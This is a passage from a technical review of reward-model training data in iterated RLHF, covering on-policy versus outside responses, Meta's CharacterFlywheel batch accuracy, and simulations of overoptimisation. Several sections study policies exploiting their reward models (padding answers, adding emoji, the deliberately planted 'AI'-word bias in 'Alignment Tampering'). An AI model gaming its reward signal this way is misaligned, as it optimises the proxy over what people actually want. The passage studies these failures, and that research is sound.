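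*InCo-DPO* (2025) found that a much stronger outside model did help one policy. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on pairs of its own responses or pairs from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, using the same reward model to pick the best and worst responses in both cases. Mistral improved more with Qwen's responses, according to a length-controlled automatic evaluation. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been through their makers' full post-training, did better with their own. One model had written both responses in each outside pair, so its style could not reveal which was better. Llama and Gemma's worse results with the outside pairs must have another cause, and the researchers blamed distribution shift.

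Whether a model's own responses help may also depend on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that they help mainly where answers are right or wrong, as in mathematics, and make little difference for open-ended tasks such as creative writing. One explanation is that a model needs to see its own mistakes to stop making them, but can learn a better writing style from almost anyone's text. Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's own responses also help in safety training.

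All of these experiments, including the one for Tülu 3, used direct preference optimisation, which depends more than a separate reward model does on labelled responses being close to the policy's own. Outside responses should therefore harm a reward model less than these results suggest. The direct evidence on reward models is more limited and consists of Baichuan's unquantified test, Qwen's accuracy table and the results for UltraFeedback.

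### Reward models from a different lineage

A reward model can also start from different weights than the policy. In the *RewardBench 2* experiment with 17 reward models, the policy was the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after supervised fine-tuning. Its average score started at 54.1. The table omits three deliberately poor reward models and covers the other 14.

| Reward model's starting point | Training labels | Number | Benchmark score | Policy's score after training | Best-of-16 score |
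|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Tülu 3, some with Skywork added | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Tülu 3 | Skywork only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tülu 3, some with Skywork added | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

Skywork is a collection of about 80,000 pairs from existing preference datasets. The values in the last column come from a different group of tasks, so they can be compared with one another but not with the policy's scores.

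The reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct had the highest benchmark scores but improved the policy least. Differences in the labels do not explain this, because two of these reward models were trained on the same combined labels, with the same settings, as one built on Tülu 3. Policies trained with those two scored 54.5 and 55.8, while the policy trained with the Tülu-based one scored 60.4. Meta and the Allen Institute built Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tülu 3 from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 model, so different post-training was enough to lower the policy's score by about five points.

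The Llama-based reward models worked badly as training targets for the policy, but they were the best at picking one response from 16 that the starting policy had already written. Overoptimisation might explain this, since a policy in training can learn to write responses that the reward model scores too highly. But the researchers recorded each run's best checkpoint, so a late decline cannot be the reason. Any exploitation must have started early, before the policy had improved much. The gap remained when the KL penalty was weaker. With only three such reward models and one starting policy, it is hard to know how general the effect is.

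The nine most successful reward models were trained mainly on responses from a wide pool of models, which counts against Lambert's use of this experiment to argue for on-policy data. For the Tülu labels, GPT-4o judged about 270,000 pairs of responses from many models. Pooled responses were evidently good enough to train reward models that raised the policy's score by about six points.

The two reward models trained only on Skywork labels come closer to testing the choice of response sampler. They share the policy's lineage but improved the policy by two or three points less than most of the others. The researchers attributed this to unfamiliar prompts. But the Tülu labels also included responses from the policy, which could explain part of the difference. Training on the same prompts with and without the policy's responses would show which matters more.

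### How far a pool should reach beyond the policy

A wide pool can teach a reward model to penalize faults the policy does not yet have. In the household-repair example, the first round of labels could not separate length from correctness. If the pool had included a model that pads its answers, annotators in round 1 would have seen two answers with the same steps and marked down the longer one. The reward model would then have learned to penalize padding before the policy could exploit it.

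The same pool might include a model that answers every question with a table. Annotators would then spend time judging tables, and the reward model would learn how much people like them, but those labels would not help train a policy that never writes tables.

Whether the policy develops a bad habit depends partly on how often the habit already appears in its responses, because reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the policy produces. A habit that appears once in 10,000 responses will turn up about 15 times in a run of 150,000 samples, which is often enough to affect training. A habit that appears once in a billion responses will almost certainly not turn up unless other changes first make it more likely. Outside models are therefore most useful when they show faults that the policy could plausibly develop.

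Random sampling from a wide pool also leaves few labels for the policy's own responses. If the policy is one of 17 equally likely models and each pair comes from two different models, it appears in about 12% of pairs, and no pair compares two of its own responses. This matters less when GPT-4 does the labelling, as it did for UltraFeedback, because more labels are cheap and other developers can reuse the dataset for their own policies. When paid annotators label responses for a single policy, each label on an irrelevant difference replaces one that might have been useful. Choosing which of the pool's responses to compare can recover some of this loss.

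Baichuan's accuracy test could detect wasted labels, but not the protection Meta hoped for, because a reward model that had learned about padding would score no higher on responses without padding. To measure that protection, a team would have to train two reward models on the same number of labels, one with outside responses and one without, then train a policy against each and have people compare the two policies. Apple, Baichuan and Alibaba have not published such a test.

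## Reward model accuracy over successive data batches at Meta

Meta has published figures on how well a reward model trained on one batch of labels judges the next batch. Apple, Baichuan and Alibaba published little about this. Meta's figures are for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between January 2024 and April 2025, it trained 15 successive versions of a 70-billion-parameter model for these chats, starting from Llama 3.1. It launched the product in July 2024, after the seventh version. Meta described this process, which it calls CharacterFlywheel, in March 2026.

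Meta's aim was engagement. After the launch, it compared each new version with the current one for a week on randomly assigned users, tracking breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of the week's periods in which a user engaged with the characters. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all.

People can find a model engaging without benefiting from it. In the randomised trials reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), people rated a relationship-seeking model more engaging and became more attached to it, but four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychosocial health. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained use was associated with lower well-being,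 though its surveys can't establish that one caused the other.

### Static chats, live chats and filtered pairs

Meta's annotators compared responses in two settings. In static chats, they judged alternative responses to an existing conversation. In live chats, they talked to the models and chose between two responses at each turn. They looked mainly for engaging responses, but also marked those that broke a character's instructions and edited some of them.

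Meta got the alternative responses by sampling from a pool of policies or by rewriting the prompt. Rewriting the prompt can produce two quite different responses from a single model, which avoids adding a second model whose style might predict the winner. But the rewritten prompt can also introduce stylistic features that predict the winner. For example, if an instruction to be playful usually produces the winning response, the reward model may learn to reward exclamation marks.

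Meta also removed pairs whose responses differed too much in length or in their use of emoji. In an earlier experiment at the company, described in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) tested two versions of a chatbot that differed only in whether responses had a minimum length. When crowdworkers chose between the two at every turn, the version with the minimum won more turns in 74% of conversations. When they rated each version's responses separately, the ratings implied a win rate of only 55%. Users see one response at a time, so side-by-side labels may exaggerate how much length matters to them.

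Removing pairs with large differences in length makes it harder for the reward model to learn that longer responses are better, but also harder for it to learn that padding is bad. In the household-repair example, a strict length filter would have removed the pairs that exposed the padding.

Meta therefore kept monitoring such features after filtering. For each one, such as the number of emoji or a stock phrase like "I feel like...", it compared chosen responses with rejected ones, and responses accepted in rejection sampling with those discarded. It also measured the feature in the policy's own responses after each stage of training. These checks can catch a habit that the filter missed or that the reward model learned from a correlated feature.

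### Accuracy on later batches

Each time a new batch of data arrived, Meta retrained its reward model on all the data so far. It tested each reward model on every batch. Four of the batches date from late 2024. In the tables below, each row is a reward model and each column is a set of test pairs. Bold figures show accuracy on the newest batch the reward model had trained on. Figures to the right are for batches it had never seen, and figures to the left are for older batches in its training data.

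Accuracy on static chats:

| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | **72.5%** | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% | 65.2% |
| October | 71.5% | **72.1%** | 55.7% | 55.5% | 67.2% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | **72.5%** | 61.9% | 72.0% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | **74.2%** | 74.6% |

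Accuracy on live chats:

| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | **60.8%** | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% | 57.3% |
| October | 63.4% | **64.4%** | 51.0% | 52.1% | 62.7% |
| November | 64.5% | 62.4% | **62.8%** | 54.6% | 63.2% |
| December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | **66.9%** | 65.0% |

The top row of each table shows the September reward model's accuracy on its own batch and on later ones. On static chats, it matched annotators' choices on 72.5% of pairs from its own batch, but on only 55.8% to 57.5% of pairs from the next three. On live chats, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to about 50%, the level of chance. October's batch closed only 25 days after September's.

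Retraining restored the accuracy. The December reward model scored 74.2% on December's static pairs and 66.9% on its live ones. On every older batch but one, it did at least as well as the reward model that had been newest at the time. The exception was October's live batch, where accuracy fell from 64.4% to 63.1%. As with Llama 2's weekly batches, training on old and new comparisons together worked. Meta did not train a reward model on the latest batch alone, so it's unclear from these figures whether the old labels helped with the new responses, which is easier to test in a simulation.

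The September reward model scored 65.2% on all static pairs combined (last column), but no more than 57.5% on any later batch. A team that tracked only the combined score would have missed most of this decline. That score would be expected if about half of the combined pairs came from September's batch.

### What could cause the drop

Each column uses the same test pairs throughout, which helps narrow the causes. The September reward model scored 57.5% on December's static pairs, while the December model scored 74.2% on them, so noise in December's labels can't explain the September model's poor result. This inference wasn't possible from Anthropic's figures, because they tracked one final reward model across different sets of pairs.

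Label noise still affects every figure in the tables. If annotators' labels go against the majority view a fifth of the time, a reward model that agrees with the majority on 80% of pairs will match only 68% of their labels. Meta measured the effect by having three annotators label the same pairs from user traffic. Training on these labels barely changed a reward model's accuracy against one randomly chosen annotator per pair (59.0% before and at most 60.2% after). On pairs where all three agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%. A test with one label per pair can hide real improvement, though unanimous pairs are also easier.

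Changes in the policy are an obvious possible cause of the drop in accuracy. In the two-dimensional demonstration by Ackermann and colleagues, accuracy fell even though a fixed formula produced the labels and there was only one prompt, so a changing policy can cause such a drop by itself.

But the pattern at Meta doesn't look like steady drift. If the policy had moved a little further from September's responses each month, the September reward model should have done worse in December than in October, but on static chats it did about equally well in both. Steady drift should also have made October's labels a better guide to November than September's were, but adding them only changed accuracy on November's static pairs from 55.8% to 55.7%. Only November's labels helped somewhat with the following batch. Live chats are weaker evidence, because accuracy there was already close to chance and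 could hardly fall further. Meta's researchers concluded that each batch captured fairly distinct preferences.

Changes in the prompts may have caused some of these differences. A week after the September batch, Meta released version 10, in which the characters began to create images without being asked, and this probably changed the conversations. The mix of topics, characters and languages may also have shifted as the product grew.

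The annotators may also have changed between batches. Smith and colleagues found that ratings of a single chatbot depended heavily on the day they collected them, perhaps because the pool of crowdworkers varied. If Meta's batches had partly different annotators, each retrained reward model could have gained accuracy by learning the tastes of the people who labelled the newest batch. That would raise the bold figures without making the reward model better at judging what users like.

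Preferences can also change over time. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) adds time to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the same response can have a different reward in September and in December, and gives labels exponentially less weight as they age. If each month cut a label's weight by 10%, a ten-month-old label would count about 35% as much as a new one. Meta's tables give little support for discounting older labels. If annotators had reversed their choices on similar pairs, fitting December's labels should have lowered accuracy on September's, but it did not. A large reward model might fit both sets of labels by using cues to which period a conversation comes from, but the batches would then have to differ in other ways too.

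Meta attributed this compatibility to its consistent instructions to annotators. It also reported adjusting those instructions after version 12, released on 25 November, to discourage emoji. The December batch closed on 29 December, so annotators may have labelled part of it under the new instructions.

Extra labelling could have separated these causes. If December's annotators had relabelled a sample of September's pairs, any change in the labels would have come from the annotators or their instructions. If they had also compared the December policy's responses to September's prompts, the difference in accuracy would have shown the effect of the policy, because the prompts and annotators would have been the same. OpenAI's summarisation team ran a simpler check of this kind in most of its batches, by repeatedly comparing two sources that never changed.

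### Why version 12 failed

Each of the four batches closed exactly a week before the release of one of versions 10 to 13. If each release used the reward model from the week before, accuracy on labelled pairs did not predict the failure of version 12. The November reward model scored 72.5% on its own static batch and 62.8% on its live one, about the same as its predecessors. Version 12 was released a week later and reduced the depth of engagement by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points.

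*RewardBench 2* showed that a reward model can be highly accurate and still be a poor training target. It also matters which models wrote the test responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) therefore measures accuracy both on responses from the policy about to be trained and on responses from a general dataset. It treats the spread of the reward model's scores as a property separate from accuracy. Meta's batches came from a pool of policies, and nobody had labelled the responses that version 12 would learn to write during training.

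Another figure did give a warning. To calculate a reward model win rate, Meta had the new and the previous version answer the same prompts and counted how often the reward model preferred the new one. It did this for internal traffic, from chats by its own testers, and for traffic from users. The table shows both, with the results of the tests on users:

| Version | Win rate, internal traffic | Win rate, user traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
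|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.7% | 52.2% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 59.4% | 53.6% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 65.8% | 63.7% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 63.7% | 66.5% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 43.7% | 70.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 57.3% | 58.8% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 57.3% | 68.1% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 50.3% | 55.7% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic and the lowest on internal traffic. Meta's explanation is that the model was overoptimised on user traffic, so its gain there did not carry over to other conversations. Internal and user traffic provide a stricter check than the two halves of one dataset that Anthropic used, because they are less likely to share the same errors.

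Reward models had overestimated Meta's progress before. For versions 2 to 7, they scored the new version higher in 53.6% to 57.6% of comparisons, while human annotators preferred it in only 50.2% to 52.5%. The largest gap was for version 4, at 57.4% for the reward models and 50.2% for the annotators.

After version 12, Meta set a ceiling of 65% for the reward model win rate and aimed for about 60%. It wrote that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit. But version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic, although a second reward model, which compares the two responses directly, gave 64.0%. Version 14 also brought the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 had also exceeded 65% and done well. Only one of the three versions above 65% failed, so the evidence for that exact limit is weak.

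A gap between the win rates on the two kinds of traffic seems to be a better warning sign. The gap was 27 percentage points for version 12, and the next largest was 11, for version 14. The three versions with the lowest win rates on internal traffic (8, 12 and 15) also had the smallest changes in breadth. Eight versions are too few to be sure, but this check needs no new labels.

Meta also considered getting fresh labels more cheaply from whether users continued a chat or gave a response a thumbs-up. Models that predicted these signals largely agreed with the preference reward model, but they had biases that a policy could exploit. Users seldom gave a clarifying question a thumbs-up, waiting instead for the final answer, so a policy trained on thumbs-up would learn to give long answers immediately instead of asking questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation,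 where flattery and goodbyes are common. Meta used these predictions only to help rank candidates in rejection sampling, where the policy has less opportunity to exploit their biases.

### Fresh prompts for reinforcement learning

In another test on users, Meta trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from chats with the latest model and the other on prompts from chats with earlier versions. The first policy produced 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the second.

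The two runs that Meta presented as a comparison of on-policy and off-policy training differed only in their prompts. In both, the policy wrote its own responses and a reward model scored them, so the result is no evidence about whether annotators should compare responses from the newest policy or from older ones.

In a chat, however, the prompt includes the model's earlier responses. Meta used fixed conversation histories and trained the policy only on the next response, so a policy trained on old traffic learned to continue conversations containing an older model's responses. Histories from fresh traffic resembled those the policy would help create after release. Newer chats also reflected newer users and features, which could account for part of the gain.

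Meta believed that policies copy the style of the conversation so far. To test this, it removed every emoji from the text the reward model read, so that the reward model couldn't reward them. The average number of emoji per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Meta concluded that the policy had picked up the habit from the conversation histories, and began cleaning them before training. However, copying would better explain why the policy used emoji at all than why it used more of them over time. The reward model may have favoured an excitable tone, which led the policy to use more emoji.

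Meta also selected among the fresh prompts, at first choosing those with the lowest average scores, which it assumed were the hardest. But its reward model scored long conversations lower regardless of quality, so role-play and romantic chats appeared four times as often as they should have. Meta then switched to prompts whose responses varied most in score. This method compares only responses to the same prompt, as annotators did when making the choices used to train the reward model.

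### How to continue a chat after each comparison

Before the launch, Meta had no user traffic, so it relied on annotators to compare each new model version with the previous one. At every turn of a chat, the annotator saw one response from each version and marked the better one. The chat then continued from one of the two responses, picked at random regardless of which the annotator had preferred.

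Smith and colleagues continued from the preferred response in their turn-by-turn comparisons, and so did Anthropic when it collected the labels for its Elo scores. This seems more natural, but the winning response becomes part of the history for the next turn, and a model may do better when it continues its own text. For instance, it can build on its own joke or keep up a tone that it set.

Suppose version A wins 75% of turns that follow its own response and 35% of turns that follow version B's. With random continuation, half of the turns follow each version, so A wins (75% + 35%)/2 = 55%. If the chat continues from the preferred response, A's win rate p settles where

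p = 0.75p + 0.35(1 − p),

which gives 58.3%. A's lead over 50% has grown from 5 points to 8.3, although neither model has changed. In general, this method divides the lead by 1 − c, where c is the difference between the two conditional win rates (0.4 here). If annotators instead tire of a model that keeps responding in its own style, c is negative and the lead shrinks.

The same feedback makes a win rate climb during a conversation. In the example, if neither version starts with an advantage from the history, A wins 55% of first turns, 57% of second turns and 57.8% of third. Smith and colleagues found that their main chatbot tended to win more often later in a conversation. They suggested this was because greetings are hard to judge and improvements accumulate, but continuing from the preferred response could also have contributed.

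A distortion of this size would have mattered to Meta because its successive versions performed so similarly. The highest win rate that any version achieved against its predecessor before launch was 52.5%, which takes at least 1,600 independent comparisons to distinguish from chance. Version 4's win rate of 50.2% takes 250,000.

Random continuation makes the comparison fair but the chats less realistic. Annotators often have to continue from a response they just rejected, and by the sixth turn only one chat in 32 has earlier responses from A alone. If A tends to repeat itself over a long conversation, annotators may never notice, because B's responses will keep interrupting the repetition. Tests on users don't have this problem, because each person talks to only one version.

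## A simulation of which past labels to keep

To measure with human annotators how much old labels help a reward model judge new responses, a team would have to run the whole series of rounds once for each rule about which labels to keep. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran this comparison in simulation, replacing the annotators with a large, fixed scoring model called a gold reward.

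### Four rounds with a gold reward

The policy was a Pythia language model with 410 million parameters. The researchers first trained it on example answers from AlpacaFarm, a collection of 52,000 instructions. The gold reward had 7 billion parameters, and the reward models trained to imitate it had 70 or 160 million. The researchers deliberately made the reward models smaller so that they couldn't match the gold reward everywhere, just as real reward models can't fully match people.

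In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold reward determined which was better. Wolf and colleagues saw no need to sample older policies again, since the saved labels already covered their responses. But none of the saved labels compared an old response with a new one, whereas many of Anthropic's and Meta's pairs did.

The researchers then trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so a policy with a KL divergence of 200 lost 0.02 points of reward. The outcome therefore depended almost entirely on how accurate the reward model was. They ran nearly every setting with eight different random seeds.

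To measure overoptimisation, they had the policy answer 2,000 held-out instructions every 300 steps, and compared the average scores from the reward model and the gold reward. Averages can hide errors on the highest-scoring responses, which influence training most, so they also compared the two distributions of scores. They rescaled both sets to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

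MMD² = average k(r, r′) + average k(g, g′) − 2 × average k(r, g).

Here r and r′ are scores from the reward model, g and g′ are scores from the gold reward, and k is near 1 for two similar scores and near 0 for very different ones. The result is about zero when the two distributions match. But MMD doesn't measure whether the same responses get high scores from both. If the scores were spread symmetrically, a reward model that ranked every response in reverse order would also get a value near zero. The average gold scores are therefore better evidence of quality.

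### Everything, a sample or the latest round

Wolf and colleagues compared three rules for the reward model's training data. By the fourth round, the rules gave these training sets:

| Rule | Labels from each of rounds 1 to 3 | Labels from round 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Equal sample from every round | 250 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

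After a single round, the policy overoptimised badly, and its gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, all three rules prevented this collapse. Keeping all the labels gave the highest gold scores, most clearly at divergences between 50 and 200, and the equal sample did slightly better than the latest round alone. The three rules already ranked in this order in the second round.

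Keeping every label did better partly because it gave the reward model four times as many labels to train on. Only the other two rules can be compared for the effect of age, since they kept equal numbers of labels, and the difference between them was small. Replacing three quarters of the newest labels with older ones did no harm and may have helped a little. The experiment had no run with 4,000 labels on the newest policy's responses, so it can't show whether old labels are as good as new ones.

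All three rules require a team to buy the same 4,000 labels, so keeping all the old ones adds only training time. Over four rounds, the reward models train on 10,000 labels in total instead of 4,000, which costs little compared with human annotation.

### How discarding labels can reopen old errors

The household-repair example shows the information a team can lose. The team learned from the round 1 labels that 100 extra words with an extra correct step were worth 2 points, and from the round 2 labels that 100 words of padding were worth −0.5 points.

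If the team discards the round 1 labels, the reward model trains only on the round 2 pairs, which differ only in length and so provide no information about correct steps. It may then give a step no value, and the policy can gain half a point by deleting a step and its 100 words. Annotators would judge that answer 2 points worse. Round 3 labels on these very short answers would show that steps matter, but padding may return if the team then discards the round 2 labels.

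Each round provides Fisher information about one direction, but training the reward model requires information about both. Real responses vary in many more ways, so the latest round usually still provides some information about old errors. That may be why using only the latest round worked fairly well in the simulation.

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a more serious failure, in which retraining on the policy's latest output reinforces the errors that the policy exploits. In a small experiment without text, the reward model trained on the 50 most recent samples and received five new ones at each of 4,000 steps, so each sample was dropped after ten steps. The policy approached the best possible action, then drifted away from it. The drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward,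 and a larger model helped substantially. Fitting the newest samples can make a small model less accurate elsewhere.

### Combining reward models from different rounds

A team can combine the reward models trained in different rounds instead of combining the labels. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' parameters to make a single model. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging scores or parameters did not clearly improve on using the newest reward model alone. With 160 million, averaging scores and taking the lowest score both did much better, and by the fourth round their results were close to those from keeping all the labels.

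The repair example suggests why it can matter whether the two reward models' scores are averaged or only the lowest is used. Suppose the round 1 model gives 100 words of padding 1 point and the round 2 model gives it −0.5. The average is 0.25, so the policy still gains from padding, but the lowest score is −0.5, which penalizes it. If the policy instead deletes a step and its 100 words, the round 1 model subtracts 2 points and the round 2 model adds 0.5. The lowest score is then −2, which penalizes the deletion too.

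This works only if the reward models' scores have a common zero point, which the Bradley–Terry formula does not provide. Using several reward models also takes more memory and computation throughout policy training, whereas keeping the labels only lengthens reward model training.

Gauthier and colleagues instead used the previous reward model to adjust the new one's scores. If a response's score falls when the reward model is retrained, the old model had probably overrated it, and the new one may still do so, so their method lowers the score further. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a version of this method won 242 comparisons against ordinary repeated training, lost 201 and tied 374. The advantage is small, and another language model judged the comparisons.

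### Where the policy starts each round

Wolf and colleagues also compared three starting points for the policy. It could restart from the original fine-tuned model, continue from the previous round's policy, or start from a mixture of the previous round's starting and final parameters:

start of this round = (1 − η) × start of last round + η × end of last round,

where η sets how much of the previous round's training to keep.

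Restarting from the original model was the most reliable. When the policy continued from the previous round, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. When it restarted each time, with the same rule for sampling labels, results improved in every round. The mixture also improved steadily, especially with the larger reward model, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

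An overoptimised policy is hard to repair because it has lost variety. If nearly all its responses share a fault, even an accurate reward model has few better ones to reward. Restarting from the original model brings back its variety, but each round must then repeat the earlier training. Restarting isn't a complete safeguard, since Llama 2's third version also restarted from the base model and still lost its skill at rhyming.

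Restarting may also make old labels more useful. At the start of each round, the policy writes responses like those in round 1, then moves towards those of later rounds. Labels from every round give the reward model examples of each stage. If it is trained on only the latest round, it has to score early responses unlike any in its data.

### Why progress slowed after three rounds

For most methods, gains became smaller after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every design. Part of the slowdown is to be expected, because when a team keeps all past labels, the second round doubles the total, but the third adds only 50% and the fourth 33%. Four rounds are also too few to tell whether progress had stopped or would have continued slowly.

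The process may not stabilize even with more rounds. Wolf and colleagues discuss a theorem about models that change the data they are later trained on. The theorem guarantees that repeated retraining settles down if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning doesn't ensure that this condition holds. For example, if the reward for a stock phrase changes from slightly negative to slightly positive, the policy may go from never using the phrase to using it in every answer.

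### When the old labels contain the error

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) tested the most successful combination, keeping all labels and restarting the policy, on an error in the first labels. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained so that, for certain prompts, its better answers mentioned "AI" and its worse ones did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the responses by helpfulness and harmlessness. It did not select for the word itself, since it chose the answer without "AI" 79% of the time when two answers had similar content.

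In the first set of labels, the word appeared only in the preferred response in 41% of pairs and only in the rejected response in 0.12%. The labels record which response was better but not why, so the reward model learned to reward both quality and the word. During the first round of training, the share of responses containing the word rose from 19% to nearly 100%.

The second and third rounds went similarly. The increase slowed in the fourth round and was much smaller in the fifth, but by then the policy's quality was also improving more slowly. Each new batch came from the best policy of the previous round, which used the word in nearly every response, so in most new pairs both responses contained it. These pairs diluted the misleading labels but gave no evidence against the word. By the fifth round, the first batch made up only a third of the data.

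In the repair example, new labels corrected the error because the policy's answers still varied in padding. Once every response has the same fault, annotators can't mark it as a fault by choosing between that policy's responses. Discarding the first batch would remove the misleading labels, but also much of what the reward model had learned about quality. It might be better to have annotators compare copies of the same answer with and without the word, though a team would first have to notice the problem. Hahm and colleagues created this link between quality and the word deliberately, and they don't know how often such links arise in ordinary training.

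### Saving responses to preserve variety

A team can also save old responses and form new pairs from them, as the researchers did in *DIVE*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on mathematics problems for up to six rounds, continuing each round from the previous round's policy. For each problem, they sampled 10 or 50 new solutions and added those saved from earlier rounds. They then removed extreme outliers and selected up to five correct and five incorrect solutions that differed as much as possible from one another.

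The table separates the effect of saving old solutions from that of selecting varied ones. The variety score is based on the number of distinct word sequences in correct solutions. The problems in MATH are harder than the school-level problems in GSM8K.

| Method | GSM8K variety (50 samples) | GSM8K accuracy | MATH variety (10 samples) | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest solutions only | 0.309 | 71.8% | 0.647 | 17.6% |
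| Add saved solutions | 0.348 | 71.6% | 0.636 | 19.4% |
| Select varied solutions | 0.440 | 71.6% | 0.662 | 17.8% |
| Both | 0.448 | 72.2% | 0.665 | 18.8% |

Most of the increase in variety came from selection. Adding saved solutions without selecting among them raised variety on GSM8K but slightly lowered it on MATH. Saved solutions were still useful as a source for the selection step. In another test on GSM8K, reusing them produced more variety from 60 samples per problem over six rounds than sampling more from the newest model did from 210. The newest model had apparently stopped writing some kinds of solution that earlier versions wrote.

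This is easier in mathematics than in preference training, because a correct solution remains correct and a program can check it. With human preferences, each new pair of an old and a new response needs a new label. Saved responses are also less useful for conversations, because each one fits only the conversation that led to it.

### Reweighting old labels towards the new policy

To reweight old labels, Ackermann and colleagues multiplied the reward model's loss on each pair by the weight

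w = [π_new(chosen) × π_new(rejected)] / [π_old(chosen) × π_old(rejected)],

where π_old is the policy that wrote the pair and π_new is the current one. A pair that the new policy would write twice as often counts twice as much. With enough labels, the weighted average loss on the old pairs equals the average loss on pairs from the new policy.

This requires the old policy to give some probability to every response that the new policy might write. Language models formally meet this condition because they give every text a probability above zero. But when labels are limited, the data will probably lack responses that the old policy almost never writes, like the padded answers in the repair example.

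The method becomes unreliable even before that point, because a few pairs can dominate. Suppose a pair has two responses of 100 tokens each, and every token is 5% more likely under the new policy. The pair's weight is 1.05 to the power 200, or about 17,300. If the other 999 pairs each have a weight of 1, this pair accounts for about 95% of the total weight. Ackermann and colleagues derived a theoretical limit on the reward model's error that is proportional to the largest possible weight. Such errors typically shrink with the square root of the number of labels, so offsetting a tenfold increase in the largest weight takes about 100 times as many labels.

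They raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of 17,300 into 1.01 and removes nearly all the correction. They also tried powers up to 0.03. Win rates varied between 70.0% and 74.4%, compared with 64.4% for standard training, and did not rise steadily as the correction became stronger. This is another reason to doubt that reweighting caused most of the gain.

Reweighting therefore works best for small changes in the policy. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, overoptimisation became severe at a KL divergence of 200. At that divergence, a typical response from the new policy is about e^200 times as probable under that policy as under the original one, so no realistic set of old labels would contain such responses. Reweighting also needs the probability that the old policy gave each response, so a team should save these probabilities or keep the old model. Responses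 that people wrote or edited have no such probability.

### What a gold reward leaves out

The gold reward stayed the same throughout these simulations, so old labels remained correct. At Meta, labels from different periods were also compatible, which *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) attributes to consistent instructions, but other teams may have to change their instructions.

Suppose annotators preferred responses with emoji 80% of the time in the first three rounds, and new guidelines reduce this to 20% in the fourth. If the rounds are the same size and the team keeps every label, 65% of the labels still favour emoji, and so will the reward model. According to *Right Now, Wrong Then*, standard training treats such a change as noise and learns the older preference, because most of the data reflects it.

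Giving less weight to older labels can correct this, but in the emoji example their weight would have to fall by almost half each round before the reward model became neutral. That would also discard much of the old labels' information about accuracy or clarity, which the new guidelines didn't affect. It would be better to relabel or remove only the pairs in which emoji could have decided the choice. Gradual changes in annotators' standards are harder to handle, because they go unnoticed unless annotators relabel some old pairs.

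Labels from a gold reward also contain no disagreement. In Ackermann and colleagues' main experiments, the gold reward always picked the higher-scoring response, however small the difference, whereas people choose almost at random between very similar responses. A policy's responses often become closer in quality as it improves, as Meta saw with Llama 2, so the newest human labels may be the noisiest. The simulation by Wolf and colleagues may therefore underestimate how much a team loses by discarding older labels, provided the team's standards have stayed the same.

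## Experiments on how to sample the two responses in a pair

In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, the latest policy generated both responses to every prompt. This is the simplest rule and the most common in research, but the policy may learn more from a label if the second response comes from a different source. Researchers have compared four main rules, mostly on policies trained with direct preference optimisation. The table counts the compute needed to generate one response from one model as 1 unit.

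| Rule | First response | Second response | Generation cost per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current against current | Current policy | Current policy | 2 |
| Current against reference | Current policy | Reference model | 2 |
| Best against worst | Highest-scoring of 8 from the current policy | Lowest-scoring of the same 8 | 8 |
| PILAF | Current policy, or a version shifted away from the reference model | Current policy, or a version shifted back towards it | 3 |

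Reward models supplied nearly all the labels in these experiments, so the results show how well a policy learns one model's preferences, which are more consistent than those of a group of human annotators.

### Why a lopsided pair teaches little

Taking the second response in each pair from the reference model becomes less useful as the policy improves, because the policy's response then wins nearly every time. But the reference model never changes, so a series of comparisons with it also tracks the policy's progress.

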